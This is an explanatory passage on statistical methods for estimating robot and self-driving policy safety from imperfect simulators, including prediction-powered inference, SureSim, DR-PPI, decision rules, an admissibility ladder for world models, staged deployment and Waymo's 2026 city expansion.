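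### Subtracting the simulator's bias

The estimate has two parts:

corrected estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The second part is called the rectifier. Suppose a warehouse policy fails in 5% of 10,000 simulated scenes, and the engineers set up 100 of those scenes on a real floor:

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
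| Fails in reality | 4 | 4 |
| Succeeds in reality | 2 | 90 |

There are eight real failures and six simulated ones, so the simulator's failure rate is 2 percentage points too low in these pairs. The corrected estimate is 5% + 2% = 7%.

The difference within a pair is +1 in four scenes, −1 in two and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 6/100 − 0.02² = 0.0596, which gives a standard error of √(0.0596 / 100), or about 2.4 points. Sampling error in the 10,000 simulated scenes adds about 0.01 points to this. The real trials alone would give an estimate of 8% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Adding the simulated scenes therefore reduces the standard error about as much as running 22 more real trials would.

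The gain is small because the simulator often fails in the wrong scenes. Its result differs from the real robot's in six scenes, almost as many as the eight in which the real robot fails. If they shared three failures instead of four, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. If the simulator had seven failures, all among the real eight, the standard error would drop to about 1.0 point, as good as roughly 700 real trials, though the formula is only a rough guide when there is a single disagreement. Running a million simulated scenes would barely improve the precision, because it is limited by the 100 pairs.

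The engineers must choose the pairs at random and must not tune the simulator on them. The real scenes also have to represent deployment conditions. Rare accidents remain difficult to estimate, because if neither the real robot nor the simulated one collides in the 100 pairs, every difference is zero, and so is the correction's standard error.

### How many robot trials this saves

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Its version, called SureSim, uses confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size, so they don't collapse to zero width when all the pairs agree. The simulator was a conventional physics engine, but the same statistics would apply to a learned one.

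One test of SureSim, which combines real and simulated trials, used a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. Researchers tested the policy on 60 other objects, pairing the average score from five real attempts at each object with the average from 100 simulated attempts. They then added simulated trials with up to 700 more objects. Real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72. The width of the 90% confidence interval for the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have needed.

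The team also tested π0, a general-purpose robot policy, with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the policy did better, but the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped, because the real scores varied less than the differences within pairs. This is discouraging for safety work because a policy that is nearly ready for deployment rarely fails, so its real results vary little and a simulator has to predict exactly where the few failures will occur.

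The proof also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, the simulated objects came from a separate library, and the team had removed the ones that were unlike the real objects.

Engineers don't know in advance whether a simulator will help. If they compute one interval with the simulator and one from real trials alone, then report the narrower, the actual confidence level may be lower than the stated one. One variant of SureSim avoids this by giving three quarters of the permitted error to the interval that uses the simulator and one quarter to the other, so that both hold together at the stated confidence level. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to finer robot tasks and builds the simulated copy of each real scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images.

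### When the new policy has never run

A policy that has never run has no real trials to pair. PERRY, by Mandyam and Meng, uses logged episodes from the old policy instead and reweights them to represent the new one. Its main method, DR-PPI, computes

estimate = average simulated return + average over logged episodes of (w · logged return − average simulated return from the same starting state)

where w is the episode's importance weight. Half of the log trains the generative model and the other half measures its bias. The halves then swap roles, and the method averages the two estimates.

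The table shows the widths of the 95% intervals on four problems. An asterisk marks an interval that missed the true value.

| Problem | True value | Reweighted log only | Synthetic episodes added without correction | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | −428.5 | 1,982 | 50* | 1,918 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007* | 1.19 |
| Simulated running cheetah | 1,976 | 272 | 142* | 282 |
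| Potassium doses in hospital records | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007* | 1.19 |

Treating synthetic episodes as real ones produced narrow intervals that missed the true value. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value, but they were narrower than intervals computed from the log alone on only two problems. Mandyam and Meng explain that the method helps little when the generative model is poor, as with the hospital records, or when the environment is deterministic, as with the cheetah.

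A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one starting state, such as a particular stage of an illness. In repeated tests, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time and CP-Gen's 92% to 98%. With only 25 or 50 repeats per problem, none of these figures is clearly different from the intended 95%.

DR-PPI still needs a log that covers the new policy. The always-fast warehouse robot's importance weights are almost certainly all zero, so the correction would subtract the simulated collisions and add nothing back, leaving an estimate of about zero. The guarantee holds only as the log grows very large, and 10,000 episodes are far too few here.

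### When to accept a model's recommendation

Often engineers need only a decision about whether to replace the current policy with one the model prefers. In the Dual-Frontier method, Zhu and colleagues accept the change only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the predicted gain, B is a limit on the model's error in such comparisons, and ξ allows for the limited number of rollouts. Suppose a warehouse model predicts that a change would prevent 30 collisions per 10,000 passes, and ξ is 5. If B is 20, the margin is +5 and the engineers accept the change. If B is 35, the margin is −10, so they keep the old policy and gather real evidence about this particular comparison. If the predicted gain were below 5, they would set the proposal aside without spending trials on it.

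The engineers find B from earlier comparisons whose real outcomes they know. In the simplest version, with 99 such comparisons and a permitted error rate α of 5%, B is the 95th smallest of the model's 99 errors. The model's error in a new comparison then exceeds B with probability at most 5%, as long as the new comparison resembles the old ones. That condition may fail if somebody has optimised the policy being tested against the model.

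If ξ is too small with probability at most δ, the chance that the rule accepts a change that brings no improvement is at most α + δ. This limit is relative to all proposals, including rejected ones, so if α + δ is 5% and the rule accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be useless or harmful.

In small simulated worlds with 16 states, the rule cut harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. The amount of real data needed grew with the inverse square of the margin, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as much data. One reused set of 664 real queries supported 200 successive decisions, which would have taken 350,400 queries if each decision had needed its own set.

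Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language-model agents that call software tools, with a learned world model proposing corrections to each call. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, average success across three benchmarks was 63% without the world model, 51% when the agent accepted every correction, and 92% with the Dual-Frontier rule. When the agent accepted only corrections with a large enough predicted benefit, without allowing for error, average success was 85%. These benchmarks measure whether the agent makes the right tool call, which is much easier to check than physical harm.

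Another possible rule is to accept a choice when several simulators agree on it. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) tested this rule by using five kinds of simulated student to choose between eight AI tutoring policies. All five predicted real students' answers adequately, but in the test domain where they agreed least, pairs of them picked the same best tutor only 27% of the time. The rule made a choice only when the simulators broadly agreed. This reduced the total loss compared with always trusting one simulator, but its choices were no better than those of a simpler rule based on one simulator's confidence. In each test, the fifth simulator stood in for real students, so the study doesn't show how the rule would do with real students.

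### Certificates that count only real outcomes

Calibrating an error bound takes real data. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves with a two-policy counterexample that using simulated episodes to make up for missing data can fail completely if a test counts predictions as measurements.

Suppose policy A always fails, scoring 0, and policy B always succeeds, scoring 1, but the model predicts the reverse. A testing program keeps an average score for each policy, with a margin of error of 1/√k after k episodes, and it counts simulated episodes as real. It certifies a policy once the bottom of that policy's range is above the top of the other's. After five simulated episodes of each policy and no real ones, A averages 1, B averages 0, and the margin is about 0.45. A's range starts at about 0.55 and B's ends at about 0.45, so the program certifies A, the policy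 that always fails.

Ma and Zhao therefore allow a model to suggest policies, generate training data and choose what to test next, but require the confidence intervals, the decision to stop testing and the reported result to come from real outcomes. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate issued this way is correct however bad the model is, although a poor model wastes real trials.

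Prediction-powered inference is consistent with this rule, even though its estimate includes simulated results. Ma and Zhao exclude only predictions that are treated as equivalent to measurements, not predictions that engineers calibrate with real data. Prediction-powered inference needs real trials to calculate both its correction and its confidence interval. In the counterexample, one real trial of each policy would show that the model's scores are off by one point in opposite directions, and the correction would reverse the ranking.

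Certifying a choice with real trials can take far more of them than finding a good one. In one task, which involved choosing a machine-learning program's settings from 1,152 combinations, a good but uncertified recommendation took 340 real evaluations. Certifying a choice to within 5% of the range took 480,555 on average, because many options were almost equally good and noise in the test made them hard to tell apart.

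If engineers want to let a model choose on its own, Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the choices it would make. The engineers repeatedly draw a pool of candidates and test only the one the model rates highest. Testing random candidates instead can be badly misleading. In one experiment, two models built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. But when each selected its top-rated candidate from 1,000, the first model never chose an overrated one and the second always did.

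If engineers check about 300 of the model's favourites and find no bad ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of its picks are bad. The result applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so the engineers have to repeat the audit after retraining or if conditions change. In the study's tests with changed objectives, a new audit of 120 evaluations restored a valid guarantee in all 24 cases.

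The experiments concerned the design of machine-learning systems, but the proofs also apply to choosing among a fixed list of policies, where each real episode is one measurement. The proofs don't yet cover certifying individual policy updates during training.

### An admissibility ladder for world models

Engineers can also examine the simulator itself before they rely on its verdicts. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose a five-level ladder for this in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026). They adapted it from methods for approving conventional simulators in safety-critical engineering. A world model must meet each level's requirements before moving to the next.

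| Level | What engineers may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Nothing about any policy | Realistic, stable video |
| L1, action-robust | The simulated world responds to the policy's actions | Rollouts that change systematically with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated rollout length | A declared range of training conditions, checks against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses inputs outside the range |
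| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at the edge of the range can be traced to the simulator or the policy | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, good simulated results are evidence of good real results | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The step from L1 to L2 matters because a simulated world can respond to every command in the wrong way. For example, a simulated car that slows down whenever the policy brakes would pass L1 even if it stopped in half the real distance.

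Ordinary logs alone aren't enough for L3. Zhu and colleagues prove that records of an agent's actions may be equally consistent with a poor decision rule and an inaccurate world model. The records can't be used to tell which was at fault if the two explanations differ only on an action nobody tried. In their simulated worlds, deliberately testing such actions raised the accuracy of identifying the cause from 50% to 100%.

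Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave both models 400 short driving scenes, each with one of eight commanded manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate program then estimated from the generated video which manoeuvre and path the car had followed.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance, where lower means closer to real video | 151.3 | 159.4 |
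| Clips that follow the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest rollout with an average error within half a lane (1.8 m) | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed actions much better. An engineer who chose between them by image quality would therefore pick the worse simulator for testing a driving policy. The gap in action-following is well above the measuring program's error of 0.77 m on real clips. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in design, training data and size, so it shows that a model with more realistic video can be worse at following actions, but not how often this happens.

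Both models beat the one-in-eight rate expected from chance and so reach L1. The team tested only the rollout-length part of L2 and none of L3 or L4, so by the ladder's standard neither model's verdicts yet count as safety evidence. Both models also handled starting and stopping poorly. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 14 m/s on a dry road takes 2.25 s to stop, including the half-second delay, and Vista's average error exceeds half a lane before then.

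The requirement for L4 is too weak for deciding whether a policy's failure rate is below a safety limit, because a simulator's results can correlate perfectly with real ones while its failure rates are wrong. Engineers also need to measure the error in the simulated failure rate, which they can do with paired trials. Paired trials give a valid estimate even when the simulator doesn't meet the ladder's requirements, although a poor simulator won't reduce the number of real trials needed.

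### Releasing a policy in stages

Real trials of a new policy expose people to it before the engineers know how safe it is. Staged deployment limits that exposure. The warehouse could proceed as follows:

1. The robots run the new policy in one aisle, with a safety filter on.
2. The engineers compare the results with the offline forecast, use the new runs as paired trials, and refit the model to the new data.
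3. If the updated upper bound on harm is below a limit they set in advance, they extend the policy to more aisles. If not, they return to the old policy.
4. They repeat the evaluation at each larger scale.

Even a very small first stage can reveal a large error. In the overheating-brakes example, the always-fast policy's real collision risk was 13.7%, not the predicted 2.0%. Overheated brakes could also make the filter fail, so the engineers might start with a padded dummy in place of a person. Twenty passes would have a 95% chance of producing at least one collision. They would also produce 140 fast steps with hot brakes, compared with about seven in the old log of 10,000 episodes.

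Small errors take far longer to find. Confirming with 95% confidence that a policy is within the warehouse's budget would take about 600 passes without a collision. The policy that goes fast 20% of the time has only a 9% chance of completing that many passes without one.

The results no longer apply if the engineers remove the filter before the wider release. Some hazards also appear only at scale, such as robots queuing at a crossing or workers ceasing to notice the robots.

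### Waymo's expansion in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, enters new cities in stages. *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company began testing there earlier in the year with a safety driver behind the wheel, who can take over much as a filter would. In July, Waymo announced the next stage, driverless rides for its own employees. It received final approval for San Diego in August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). On 2 September it began gradually admitting the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

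The service opened to the public about eight weeks after the company announced the employee rides. If 100 cars each drove 100 miles a day over that period, they would cover 560,000 miles. That is enough to find frequent problems, such as a junction the software handles badly or a bad pick-up point. It would provide almost no evidence about the risk of death, because human drivers would have only about a 0.6% chance of a fatal crash over the same distance.

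The company's overall record is much longer. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver, along with the company's estimate that its technology reduces crashes by up to 94% compared with human drivers. A record of that length can give a precise rate for ordinary crashes, but it is too short to do the same for deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 220 million miles, they would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

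"Up to" also means that 94% is the most favourable figure. It comes from cities where Waymo already operates, so applying it to a new city assumes similar enough roads, weather and vehicles. National crash counts are no better a test of the expansion. Regulators recorded about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in early 2026, up from 85 a month the year before, but those totals cover every company and don't account for how much farther the cars drove.

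Some failures appeared only in regular service. Waymo cars have driven onto flooded roads in extreme weather, and during the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, several sat in traffic until their batteries ran out. Waymo chose Denver, where it snows, partly to test its cars in the cold. But the employee-only rides there took place in summer, so they couldn't show how the cars handle a snowstorm without a driver.
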